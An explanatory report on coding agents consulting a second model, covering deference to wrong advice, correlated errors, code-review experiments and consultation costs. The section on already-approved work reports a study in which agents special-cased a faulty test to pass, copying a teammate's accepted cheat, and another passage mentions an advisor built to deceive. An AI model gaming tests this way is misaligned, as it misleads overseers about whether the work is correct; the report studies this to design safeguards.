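The two models with the highest original scores lost the most, so skill at fixing bugs doesn't seem to protect against wrong suggestions. Some of the drop may instead come from losing helpful diagnoses, because the wrong suggestion replaced any diagnosis in the original bug report. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, however, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 61.5% to 63.0%.

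Developers train models to do what users ask, so agents may trust a user's hunch more than a tool's output. Yang and colleagues tested this with six models by presenting the same false content as coming from either a tool or the user. The source made little difference for summaries written by another model, where agents repeated 39% of the false claims from a tool and 37% of those from the user. For arithmetic, agents trusted the tool far more, repeating 40% of its false results and 2% of the user's. Advice from a second model is more like a summary than a computed number, so Wu and colleagues' results may well carry over to consultations.

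None of these experiments tested the most relevant case, a stronger advisor that is honestly mistaken. Robinson and colleagues' advisor was trying to deceive, and Wu and colleagues' suggestions were wrong by design. An honest advisor would be wrong less often, but its mistakes might be harder to spot, since it would have no reason to argue for advice it could see was bad. There is some evidence that newer models judge advice better. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested how seven models relied on imperfect partners, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol was close to optimal while others had systematic faults.

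With a race condition, the agent's tests may seem to confirm wrong advice. If the second model recommends a change that only makes the double claim rarer, the stronger model's opinion and a long series of passing tests may both mislead the agent.

### When a check has already approved the work

An automatic check's approval can lead agents to accept solutions they would otherwise reject. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special-casing the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

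The cheats came from teammates rather than a stronger advisor, so this doesn't directly measure deference. An agent that sees the passing code learns both how to cheat and that it can get away with it. Vaid separated these effects by keeping the cheat the same and changing only the label. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. So part of the influence came from the approval, though most agents copied the cheat even without it.

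The experiments on warnings are more directly relevant to a second model that objects to a patch. In these experiments, an honest teammate posted a message that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record hadn't labeled the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had marked it as accepted.

ARIA's advisor often raised its objections at a similar point, after the code had run cleanly and just before delivery, and Flash often ignored them. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. If it isn't, an objection will have more effect before the agent sees a passing test than after. This favors asking for advice before the first edit, although the advisor has less information then.

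Another option is to weaken the approval. A note in the record about the faulty test reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of Vaid's experiments. Similarly, a program that tests for race conditions could follow "50 passed" with a note that a useless patch would pass all 50 runs 78% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes agents more likely to follow the advice.

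Models differ greatly in how much an accepted cheat affects them. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but a team can't assume that a different model will do the same.

### Checking the advice before following it

A prompt can make agents more skeptical, but it may also make them reject good advice. Yang and colleagues compared three prompts on six models. Without extra instructions, agents given a false sub-agent summary repeated the false claim 39.0% of the time. Telling them to compare the summary with what they already knew lowered this to 29.3%, but cut accuracy with true summaries from 68.1% to 63.7%. Telling them to verify conflicts with further tool calls lowered the rate only to 35.2%, but accuracy with true summaries rose slightly, to 69.9%. Asking them to disclose conflicts made almost no difference.

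Verifying the advice is probably the better choice for a coding agent. The agent consults a stronger model because its own judgment has failed, so telling it to trust that judgment over the advice defeats much of the purpose. The coding agent also has better ways to verify than the agents in this test, which could only ask for another summary.

Robinson and colleagues built a more formal safeguard. For each piece of advice, the agent's model estimates how much the recommended action would help. The surrounding program uses these estimates to update a running score of the advisor's usefulness, then compares that score with an estimate of the agent's own ability to determine whether the agent should follow the advice. When the advice was misleading, the safeguard brought performance back to about the level without an advisor, and it kept most of the benefit of good advice. However, a debugging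 session with only two or three consultations would provide little history for the score.

In group discussions between models, too, access to evidence reduced failures more than reorganizing the group did. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed discussions with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, but the failed groups recovered much less often. A wrong view of the problem persisted in 60% of the failures and only 8% of the successes. Letting the models look up documents cut the failure rate on two question-answering benchmarks from 75% to 36%. Giving the models explicit roles or putting one in charge had no detectable effect on the failure rate.

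These were mostly small models debating as equals, but the result suggests that a coding agent should ask for advice it can test. "Use a better locking strategy" leaves the agent to decide whether it trusts the advisor. But if the advisor says "Worker B can check `job.owner` after A releases the first lock and before A takes the second", the agent can read the code to see whether that gap exists, then add a pause between the two locked sections and rerun the test. If the advisor is right, the pause should make the double claim much more frequent, which would give the agent a reason to follow the advice regardless of who gave it.

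## Whether a different model catches different mistakes

A second model can help because it is stronger or because it makes different mistakes. If the benefit comes from strength, the best adviser is the most capable model available, whoever made it, or perhaps the same model at higher effort. If it comes from making different mistakes, the adviser should be from another model family (one developer's models with a shared training lineage), even if it is no stronger. Most product announcements mention both reasons, which makes it hard to tell which one produced the results.

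### How much a second model could add

Suppose the main agent's model misses 40% of bugs and the second model misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. But some bugs are hard for every model, so misses tend to go together. If a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, the share that both models miss is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

| Correlation | Bugs both models miss | Improvement on the second model alone |
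|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 23% | 7 points |
| 0.8 | 30% | none |

Replacing the main agent's model with the second one would cut misses from 40% to 30%, so that part of the gain comes from the second model's strength. Any reduction below 30% comes from the two models missing different mistakes. With these miss rates, the correlation between their misses can be at most about 0.8, at which point the main agent's model catches nothing that the second model misses.

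Even models with dissimilar training can have correlated misses if some bugs can't be diagnosed from the transcript. Suppose that for 20% of the bugs, the transcript lacks a log line that any model would need. Of the other 80%, one model misses 25% and the other misses 12.5%, independently. Their overall miss rates are still 40% and 30%, but they both miss 22.5% of all the bugs, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.5. Choosing an adviser from another family wouldn't help with the 20% that lack the log line. Pinto's five concurrency incidents, which all lacked some evidence from production, may belong in this group.

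### Choosing between two answers

The 12% and 23% hold only if the agent uses the right answer whenever either model finds it. But an agent with two conflicting diagnoses has to pick one. With independent misses, both models are right on 42% of bugs, only the second is right on 28%, and only the main agent's model is right on 18%. If the agent picks at random whenever they disagree, it is right 65% of the time, which is worse than always following the second model (70%).

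To beat 70%, the agent has to pick correctly in more than 61% of the cases where exactly one model is right. With a correlation of 0.5, there are fewer such cases, and the agent has to pick correctly in more than 71% of them, because the second model is right that often. For a race condition, the agent can sometimes find out which diagnosis is right by forcing the ordering that one of them gives as the cause.

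Combining two models' output is easier in code review, because the agent can look into every issue that either model flags. But it also gets more false alarms.

### Shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests

The largest studies of shared mistakes use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

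The correlation in the formula depends on whether both models miss a bug, not on whether they give the same wrong answer. Shared wrong answers still matter in a consultation, because an adviser that repeats the main agent's wrong diagnosis seems to confirm it independently.

Kim and colleagues also found that, on the first set of questions, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So a strong model from another developer won't necessarily make different mistakes. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

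Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, simply because each is usually right. The measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and divides by the most that could remain:

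similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Similarity also distorts how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

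Kim and colleagues also found that model judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated stronger models because they couldn't recognize a correct answer to a question they had gotten wrong. A main agent that weighs advice from a stronger model is in much the same position.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. There are also many more ways to misdiagnose a bug in a large program than to get a multiple-choice question wrong, so two models that both fail to diagnose the bug may well blame different causes.

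### Experiments on code review

For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. A new Claude session caught 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64. Both caught 35, and neither caught 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors. The correlation is roughly 0.31. The two models missed many of the same errors, but each caught more than 20 that the other missed.

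Claude and GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude sessions caught 42.7%. Diversity may not explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer in this comparison. Claude's three runs caught 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the weaker session in any Claude pair was well behind GPT-5.4. Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where every review succeeded. The mixed pair caught 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76, a difference small enough to be chance.

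The result is even less clear for code. On the code modules, a single Claude review had an F1 score, which penalizes false alarms as well as missed errors, of 40.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% at best. GPT-5.4's advantage came from the tutorials, where it scored 42.1% and Claude scored 24.5%. The automatic scoring matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, which may also have favored GPT-5.4 because most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English.

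A different model didn't help when it was weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from a third developer, scored no higher than a new Claude session. The outside reviewers also made their own mistakes. Song traced 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in 136 of these the reviewer wrongly flagged a feature or tool mentioned in Claude's work as nonexistent.

Chance affects such comparisons more than they usually allow for. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), two versions of a review system started with identical prompts, and each ran three times on eight cases with a planted defect. The first version caught the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the second in 20. A second pass then added three catches for the first version and two for the second. The initial difference of five catches, despite identical prompts, was therefore larger than the effect Kwon wanted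 to measure.

Kwon had expected the second pass to work better if the reviewer could see the findings of a model from another family. The version that showed those findings finished with 18 catches and the version that hid them finished with 22, a difference that is also small enough to be due to chance. If a developer runs Claude once and GPT once and each catches something the other missed, two runs of Claude might have shown the same thing.

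### When the reviewer is weaker than the writer

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of models reviewing their own solutions, which many comparisons lack. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the same 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or its own correction.

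| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Failures fixed | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

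Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18 points, but GPT-5.5 gained 13 points by reviewing its own work. Claude alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude's help. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it fixed three of Claude's ten failures, the same number Claude fixed on its own. These results closely track how strong each model is, and little of the improvement seems to come from the models catching different mistakes.

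A fresh view seemed to help in at least one case. Claude had tried to solve a problem by counting connected components, which was wrong, and GPT-5.5 replaced this with a correct method based on a tree. But GPT-5.5 also broke 13 working solutions, in one case by replacing a correct sorted list with a faulty heap. Unlike these pipelines, a main agent that receives only advice can reject a bad rewrite.

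A model can catch many more mistakes at higher effort, without help from a different model. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. The reviewers could run code. Every patch passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Between low and high effort, the share of wrong patches accepted fell from 67% to 45% for Opus 5.5, from 65% to 49% for Sonnet 5.5, and from 78% to 51% for Haiku 5.5.

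Even the best setting accepted 45% of the 55 wrong patches. That figure may be too harsh, because for 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not have asked for the behavior that the stricter test checks. Still, a second reviewer could catch some of the patches the first one missed. If another model also missed 45%, and the correlation between the two models' misses were 0.31, as in Song's data, both would accept about 28% of the wrong patches. This is only an illustration, because the errors and reviewers in Song's data were quite different.

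### GitHub's Rubber Duck

In April 2026 GitHub added an experimental reviewer called Rubber Duck to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. When the main agent runs on a Claude model, Rubber Duck runs on GPT-5.4. It returns a short list of concerns, such as missed details, doubtful assumptions and edge cases, and the main agent decides what to change.

On complex work, the main agent may ask for a critique at three checkpoints:

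- **After drafting a plan.** GitHub expects the largest benefit here, because later work builds on early mistakes.
- **After a complex implementation.** The reviewer looks for edge cases in the new code.
- **After writing tests, before running them.** The reviewer looks for missing tests and faulty assertions before a passing run can make the agent overconfident.

The agent can also ask for a review when it is stuck in a loop, and the user can ask for one at any time. The third checkpoint especially suits race conditions. Before the agent sees 50 passing runs, a reviewer could point out that the test never counts how often each job ran, or that 50 runs are too few.

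In GitHub's test on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that span at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. GitHub didn't publish the underlying solve rates, so readers can't tell how large the gap was or whether the 3.8% and 4.8% gains are relative or in percentage points.

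The announcement describes three catches:

- In OpenLibrary, an online book catalog, the agent proposed a scheduler that would have started and exited immediately without running any jobs. One of the scheduled tasks was also an infinite loop.
- Elsewhere in OpenLibrary, a loop overwrote the same dictionary key each time round. Every search query silently lost three of its four facet categories, with no error.
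- In the forum software NodeBB, new code stopped writing a key in the Redis database that three other files still read. This would have quietly broken the email confirmation page and some cleanup code.

An agent that relies on error messages easily misses bugs like these. But none of the three is a race condition, and a careful reader could find them all from the code alone, without knowing the order in which operations ran.

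GitHub's explanation is that a model reviewing its own work has "the same blind spots" that its training gave it. The evaluation doesn't test this, because it doesn't report results for Sonnet reviewed by another Sonnet session or by Opus. GPT-5.4 was also a very strong model at the time. Amp called it "the best model in the world right now" in a March 2026 post that Releasebot's *Ampcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. So a stronger Claude model might have closed as much of the gap as a reviewer.

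### Amp's oracle from 2025 to 2026

Amp has the longest public record of pairing models, and the pairs changed often. The dates below come mainly from Amp's *News* (2026).

| Date | Main agent | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| March 2026, "smart" mode | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| March 2026, "deep" mode | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
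| July 2026, "ultra" mode | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July 2026, "high" mode | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | Claude Fable 5 |
| July 2026, "medium" mode | GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort |
| July 2026, "low" mode | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| From 23 October 2026 | Any model on offer | Same model as the main agent, unless the user installs a plugin |

Amp first justified consulting a second model by its stronger reasoning. In *How to use the Oracle in Amp*, Tanner describes o3 as slower and more expensive but capable of deeper reasoning, while Sonnet 4 did the everyday work. When GPT-5 replaced o3 in October 2025, Amp cited both its reasoning and its "different training lineage" among the reasons it made a good partner for the more proactive Sonnet.

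In March 2026 Amp replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 as its oracle, and the quality of the oracle's answers in internal tests rose from 60.8% to 68.2%. The post that Releasebot reproduces doesn't explain how Amp scored the answers. The figures compare two oracles, so they can't show how much either one improved the main agent's work, or whether a Claude oracle would have done as well.

Amp added the oracle to its "deep" mode on the same day, although that mode's main agent already ran on a GPT model. Amp argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was a coding specialist and GPT-5.4 was an all-rounder, so their different training goals and system prompts gave "two distinct voices in the same conversation". Three weeks later, GPT-5.4 became the main model in that mode. Amp announced no new oracle, so the main agent and the oracle seem to have run on the same model from then on.

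By July 2026, Amp's two most capable modes paired Claude with GPT, each reviewing the other. In the default mode, "medium", the oracle was the same model as the main agent, run at higher effort. About two-thirds of new conversations used that mode by the end of the month, so for most users the oracle was stronger than the main agent only because of the higher effort setting.

In October, Amp still described its more capable modes as pairing different frontier models so that one could review the other's reasoning, and users could choose the oracle's model themselves. An update of 23 October to Amp's *Customize Your Dial* ended this by tying sub-agents to the main agent's model, and Amp now offers the old oracle as a plugin. Neither page gives a reason for the change. In November, Amp replaced its modes with a plain choice of models, and its *Model Selector* lists Claude Opus 5.5 as the default.

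### Have the models converged?

In July 2026, Amp argued in *Who Cares About the Model?* that the choice of model no longer mattered much to most users. The company had changed its default model overnight from Claude Opus 4.8, which was used for 55% of new conversations, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Amp received no complaints, and hardly anyone installed the plugin that restored Claude as the default.

Amp concluded that switching frontier models wouldn't visibly change the result for one engineer on one task. The difficulty of the task, the context the user provides and how carefully the user reviews the output matter more. Amp still compares models because small differences add up over many conversations. Amp's post doesn't discuss the oracle.

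This seems to contradict GitHub's case for a reviewer from another model family, but both could be right. User satisfaction is some evidence that two models are about equally useful, but not that they fail on the same bugs. Two models that each solve 70% of tasks might fail on the same 30% or on entirely different tasks. In Song's experiment, the overall scores of a new Claude session and GPT-5.4 were not statistically distinguishable, but both found only 35 of the 85 errors they caught between them.

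If models become equally strong, the main reason to consult a second one will be that it makes different mistakes, and that reason will disappear if their mistakes converge too. Kim's and Goel's results suggest that mistakes are converging, though they cover only older models on multiple-choice questions. Song's results suggest that mistakes remain different, with weaker statistics but on tasks closer to real work.

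The strengths developers attribute to each model family are a poor guide because they contradict each other and don't last. In 2025, Amp used GPT models for hard reasoning and Claude for carrying out the work. In *Amped up*, De Deyne (2026) instead preferred Claude for "heavy thinking" and Codex for user interfaces, but found by August 2026 that the differences were fading. Xiang and colleagues had the impression that Claude repaired one fault at a time while GPT-5.5 tended to start over, but they based this on a few cases, which they didn't count.

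A new version can also lose its predecessor's habits. Amp found that Opus 4.6 tended to fill in gaps in a vague request, and sometimes solved a related problem instead, while Opus 4.7 was more likely to stop and ask. A model's behavior also depends partly on its instructions. GPT-5.4 was too talkative for Amp's "deep" mode, so Amp tuned it to behave like GPT-5.3-Codex.

A team can learn more from its own old bugs than from these reputations. It could run the main agent's model twice on each bug and the proposed adviser once, then compare the adviser with the second run on the bugs that the first run missed. If the adviser solves no more of these than the second run, the team gains nothing by paying for a model from another family. If it solves more, testing a stronger model from the main agent's own family would help to show whether the adviser did better because it is different or because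 it is stronger.

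## What a consultation costs and what it gains

The price of a consultation depends mostly on how much text the second model reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a coding agent sends this model a 100,000-token transcript, the input costs $0.80. If the model then produces 1,800 tokens of reasoning and advice, the top of the range that Anthropic calls typical, the output costs about $0.07.

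| Part of the call | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | 100,000 | $8 | $0.80 |
| Reasoning and advice | 1,800 | $40 | $0.07 |

The call costs about $0.87, and 92% of that pays for reading the transcript. Anthropic's documentation calls output "the advisor's largest cost driver", which can be true when the transcript is short. An output token costs five times as much as an input token, so 1,800 output tokens cost more than the reading only if the transcript is shorter than 9,000 tokens. In Anthropic's sample billing record, which has 823 input tokens and 1,612 output tokens, output makes up about 91% of the cost. An agent hunting a race condition passes 9,000 tokens early, after opening a few files and a test log or two.

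The price of a call rises during the session. A call costs $0.23 at 20,000 tokens, when the agent has just found and read the relevant files. A final check of the patch at 100,000 tokens costs almost four times as much, and the learned controller ARIA made this type of call most often on coding tasks.

Anthropic leaves the second model's tokens out of the request's headline totals and lists them separately, because the two models have different prices. A cost log that adds up only the headline totals will leave out the cost of every consultation.

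### Caching, output caps and waiting

Prompt caching is off by default in the advisor tool, but it can make later calls in a session cheaper. Writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading from Fable 5.2's cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price.

Anthropic puts the break-even point at roughly three calls per conversation. This is surprising at first, since such cheap reading should pay for itself on the second call. It doesn't because the transcript grows between calls:

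| Transcript length at each call | Reading cost without caching | With a five-minute cache | With a one-hour cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 and 100,000 tokens | $0.96 | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 tokens | $1.44 | $1.02 | $1.62 |

With two calls, the cache loses money because it saves on only the 20,000 tokens that both calls read, while the agent pays the 25% surcharge on everything. With a third call in the middle, the cache saves money overall. But the ordinary cache expires after five minutes, and an agent that runs a test 600 times between calls may well take longer than that. Writing to the one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price, so in this example it loses money even with three calls.

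In Claude Code, Anthropic doesn't cache the transcript the second model reads, and users can't turn caching on, so they pay for the full transcript again on every call. Claude Code also has no setting to limit the number of calls, although users can ask for fewer in their instructions.

Developers who use Anthropic's API can also cap the second model's output. The server gives the second model a count of its remaining tokens, so the model can shorten its answer. On a hard reasoning benchmark, where uncapped answers averaged 4,200 to 5,900 tokens, a cap of 2,048 reduced the average to between 630 and 840 with almost no answers cut off. A cap of 1,024 cut off about 10% of answers.

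At Fable 5.2's prices, the larger cap would save about $0.17 per call on problems like these. Anthropic detected no loss of quality, but it tested only 40 problems per setting, too few to rule out a drop of ten percentage points. The cap limits reasoning as well as advice, and an agent usually asks for help with a race condition because the problem needs more reasoning. A team should therefore test a cap on its own bugs before relying on it.

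Waiting can cost more than the tokens. If a developer earning $60 an hour does nothing else during a five-minute call, the wait costs $5, nearly six times the price of the call. A slow call can also make the main agent's cache expire. Martin explains that the cache's five-minute lifetime counts from the start of the request, so after a longer wait the main agent has to write its whole transcript to the cache again. For a main agent on Claude Sonnet 5 with a 100,000-token transcript, this raises the cost of reading the transcript on the next step from $0.02 to $0.25. Amp's oracle averaged 4.9 minutes per call in March 2026, so many calls like these would run past the limit.

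### When a call pays for itself

A call can pay for itself by saving the main agent some steps or by making success more likely. With q₀ and q₁ again as the chances of success without and with advice, a call pays when

(q₁ − q₀) × V + s × m > A

Here V is the value of a solved task, s is the number of steps saved, m is the cost of one step, and A is the cost of the call.

The price of a step can be calculated from the main agent's token rates. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate, according to *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026). Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, half of them written by the model. With 100,000 tokens already in the cache, a step costs $0.02 for reading the cache, $0.0025 for adding to it and $0.005 for output, or about $0.0275.

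If the advice doesn't affect the chance of success, the $0.87 call has to save about 32 steps to break even. An agent stuck in a loop of similar fixes can waste that many. But if the agent would have fixed the bug in ten more steps, the call costs more than it saves.

If the advice saves no steps but a fix is worth $50, the call only has to raise the chance of success by 1.7 percentage points to cover its cost. Almost any sensible call about a stubborn race condition does that. It remains unclear whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, especially if spent on running the stronger model for the whole task.

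### Cheaper cache reads favor the stronger model

This example keeps the same assumptions and uses a session of 100 steps that ends with a transcript of 100,000 tokens. The single early call comes when the transcript reaches 20,000 tokens, and the three calls come at 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000. The second model's input isn't cached. Fable 5, the June 2026 model, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

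| Arrangement | With Fable 5 | With Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | $1.75 | $1.75 |
| Sonnet 5 with one early call | $2.04 | $1.98 |
| Sonnet 5 with three calls | $3.82 | $3.41 |
| Fable throughout | $8.75 | $4.00 |

Running Fable throughout became much cheaper because Anthropic cut the price of cache reads from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens, the same as for Sonnet 5. In a 100-step run, the main agent rereads its transcript from the cache at every step, so the saving applies 100 times. The cut doesn't make it cheaper to consult a second model that reads the transcript without a cache.

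With Fable 5, a session with three consultations cost 44% as much as using Fable for everything. With Fable 5.2, it costs 85% as much, and Fable alone would cost no more than the two models together if it finished the job in 88 steps instead of 100. A session with only one early consultation still costs half as much as using Fable throughout. These figures depend on the assumed session, but the saving should also shrink with Fable 5.2 in any long session that uses caching.

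Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommends starting with the most capable generally available model and then adjusting its effort because, as Hallie said, stronger models often need fewer steps. In Martin's example from the coding benchmark CursorBench 3.2, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost, and it would have cost about 40% less even at Fable 5's prices. A team considering a second model should therefore also test the stronger model alone at low effort.

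### Anthropic's own results

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. *Fable 5 Is Expensive, but Anthropic Published the Cost-Saving Answer* (2026), an independent blog post, gives the scores as 74.8% and 72.1%. Each of the five trials covered 300 problems in nine programming languages, so the gain is about eight more problems solved per trial.

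The blog post attributes the lower cost to better plans, which reduce Sonnet's trial and error. That is plausible, but the two runs also differed in other ways. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason before it responds. With the advisor, Sonnet had thinking off and used Anthropic's suggested prompt for coding tasks. Turning off thinking saves output tokens with or without an advisor, and the prompt could have changed the score. Running Sonnet alone with thinking off and the same prompt would have shown how much the advice contributed.

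The comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is cleaner because thinking was off in every run and Anthropic didn't use its suggested coding prompt with the advisor. Sonnet with an Opus advisor again scored higher and cost less than Sonnet alone over five attempts at each of 89 tasks.

Haiku 4.5 gained far more, though on web research rather than coding. Its score on the BrowseComp benchmark rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with an Opus advisor. This was still 29% below Sonnet's score, but it cost 85% less. Haiku with the advisor answered more questions correctly than Haiku alone, but also cost more.

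By July, Anthropic was recommending the same arrangement for Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro for 63% of the cost, or about 68% of the cost per solved task. It called the advisor roughly once per task. Judging how much the advice helped also requires Sonnet 5's score without it. The advice would close most of the gap between the two models if Sonnet 5 alone reached 60% of Fable 5's score, but would add little if it reached 85%.

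The measured 63% is also much higher than the 23% for one early call to Fable 5 in the illustrative session. Sonnet 5 probably needed more steps or longer outputs than Fable 5 on the same tasks. The 63% predates the price cuts, so the saving relative to Fable 5.2 is likely to be smaller.

### Advice on short tasks

Lehrburger, who works at Anthropic, found a case where the advisor didn't pay. An agent had to decide whether to approve, deny or escalate each of ten insurance claims, usually in three or four requests per claim. Lehrburger ran each setup twice:

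| Setup | Correct out of 10, by trial | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 and 4 | $0.019 |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 advisor | 9 and 7 | $0.111 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 9 and 8 | $0.050 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 advisor | 8 and 8 | $0.063 |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 10 and 10 | $0.050 |
| Opus 5, low effort | 10 and 10 | $0.121 |

Raising Sonnet's effort by one level worked better than giving it an advisor, and cost less. For Haiku, the advisor corrected some mistakes but made each claim nearly six times as expensive, close to the price of running Opus for everything. Ten claims are too few to measure accuracy well, and Anthropic considers the advisor a poor fit for short tasks.

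The main agent was right on the claims where it asked for advice, and its mistakes were on borderline claims that it decided alone. Lehrburger suggests triggering the consultation with a signal that is easy to check, such as a payout above some threshold. For race conditions, the signal could again be mixed test results on the same code.

### What ARIA's consultations bought

Sowietzki and colleagues also recorded what their 50 coding tasks cost. Flash alone solved 18% for $11.48, Pro alone solved 62% for $45.90, and Flash with ARIA solved 48% for $22.09.

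The share of the performance gap that the consultations closed is

(48 − 18) / (62 − 18) = 30 / 44 ≈ 68%

and the share of the extra cost is

(22.09 − 11.48) / (45.90 − 11.48) = 10.61 / 34.42 ≈ 31%

Consultation can fairly be compared with splitting tasks between the two models at random. If a team randomly assigned 68% of the tasks to Pro and the rest to Flash, it would expect to solve 48% of them for $34.95. Consultation reached the same success rate for $12.86 less.

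The result was weaker on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where ARIA closed 44% of the gap for 30% of the extra cost. On simulated customer service, it closed 81% of the gap for 15% of the extra cost.

The study also tested several other ways to divide the coding tasks between Flash and Pro. RouteLLM picks one of the models before the work starts. FrugalGPT starts with the cheaper model and switches to the stronger one if a scoring method rates the result poorly. AutoMix has the cheaper model check its own answer and switches if the check fails.

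| Method | Solved | Cost for 50 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0% | $11.48 | $1.28 |
| One call at the first contact point | 24.0% | $10.90 | $0.91 |
| Fixed heuristic | 41.3% | $21.50 | $1.04 |
| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 | $0.92 |
| FrugalGPT | 31.3% | $22.61 | $1.44 |
| RouteLLM | 30.0% | $25.03 | $1.67 |
| Every contact point, up to ten calls | 54.7% | $27.81 | $1.02 |
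| Pro alone | 62.0% | $45.90 | $1.48 |
| AutoMix | 52.0% | $59.68 | $2.30 |

Flash with one early call solved three more tasks than Flash alone and cost 5% less in total. This supports Anthropic's explanation that early advice can save more than it costs by shortening the work, though the difference is small. AutoMix was the worst value, costing 30% more than running Pro throughout and solving fewer tasks.

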